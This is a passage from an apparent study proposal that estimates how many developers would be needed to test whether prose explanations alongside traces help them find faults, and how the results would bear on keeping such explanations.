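The diagnosis part would take 80 minutes, with eight faulty and eight sound cases at five minutes each. If the correlation between one developer's answers is 0.2, about 30 developers per group, or 120 in all, would be enough to detect a difference between a group that finds 40% of the faults and one that finds 60% (5% significance, 80% power). Detecting a difference in false alarms or in the effect of wrong explanations could take more developers.

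If developers given both the trace and the prose explanation found more faults than those given only the trace, without raising more false alarms, the prose would be worth keeping. If they were only faster and more confident, and followed wrong reasons as readily as right ones, operators would be better off with the trace and a few automatic warnings.
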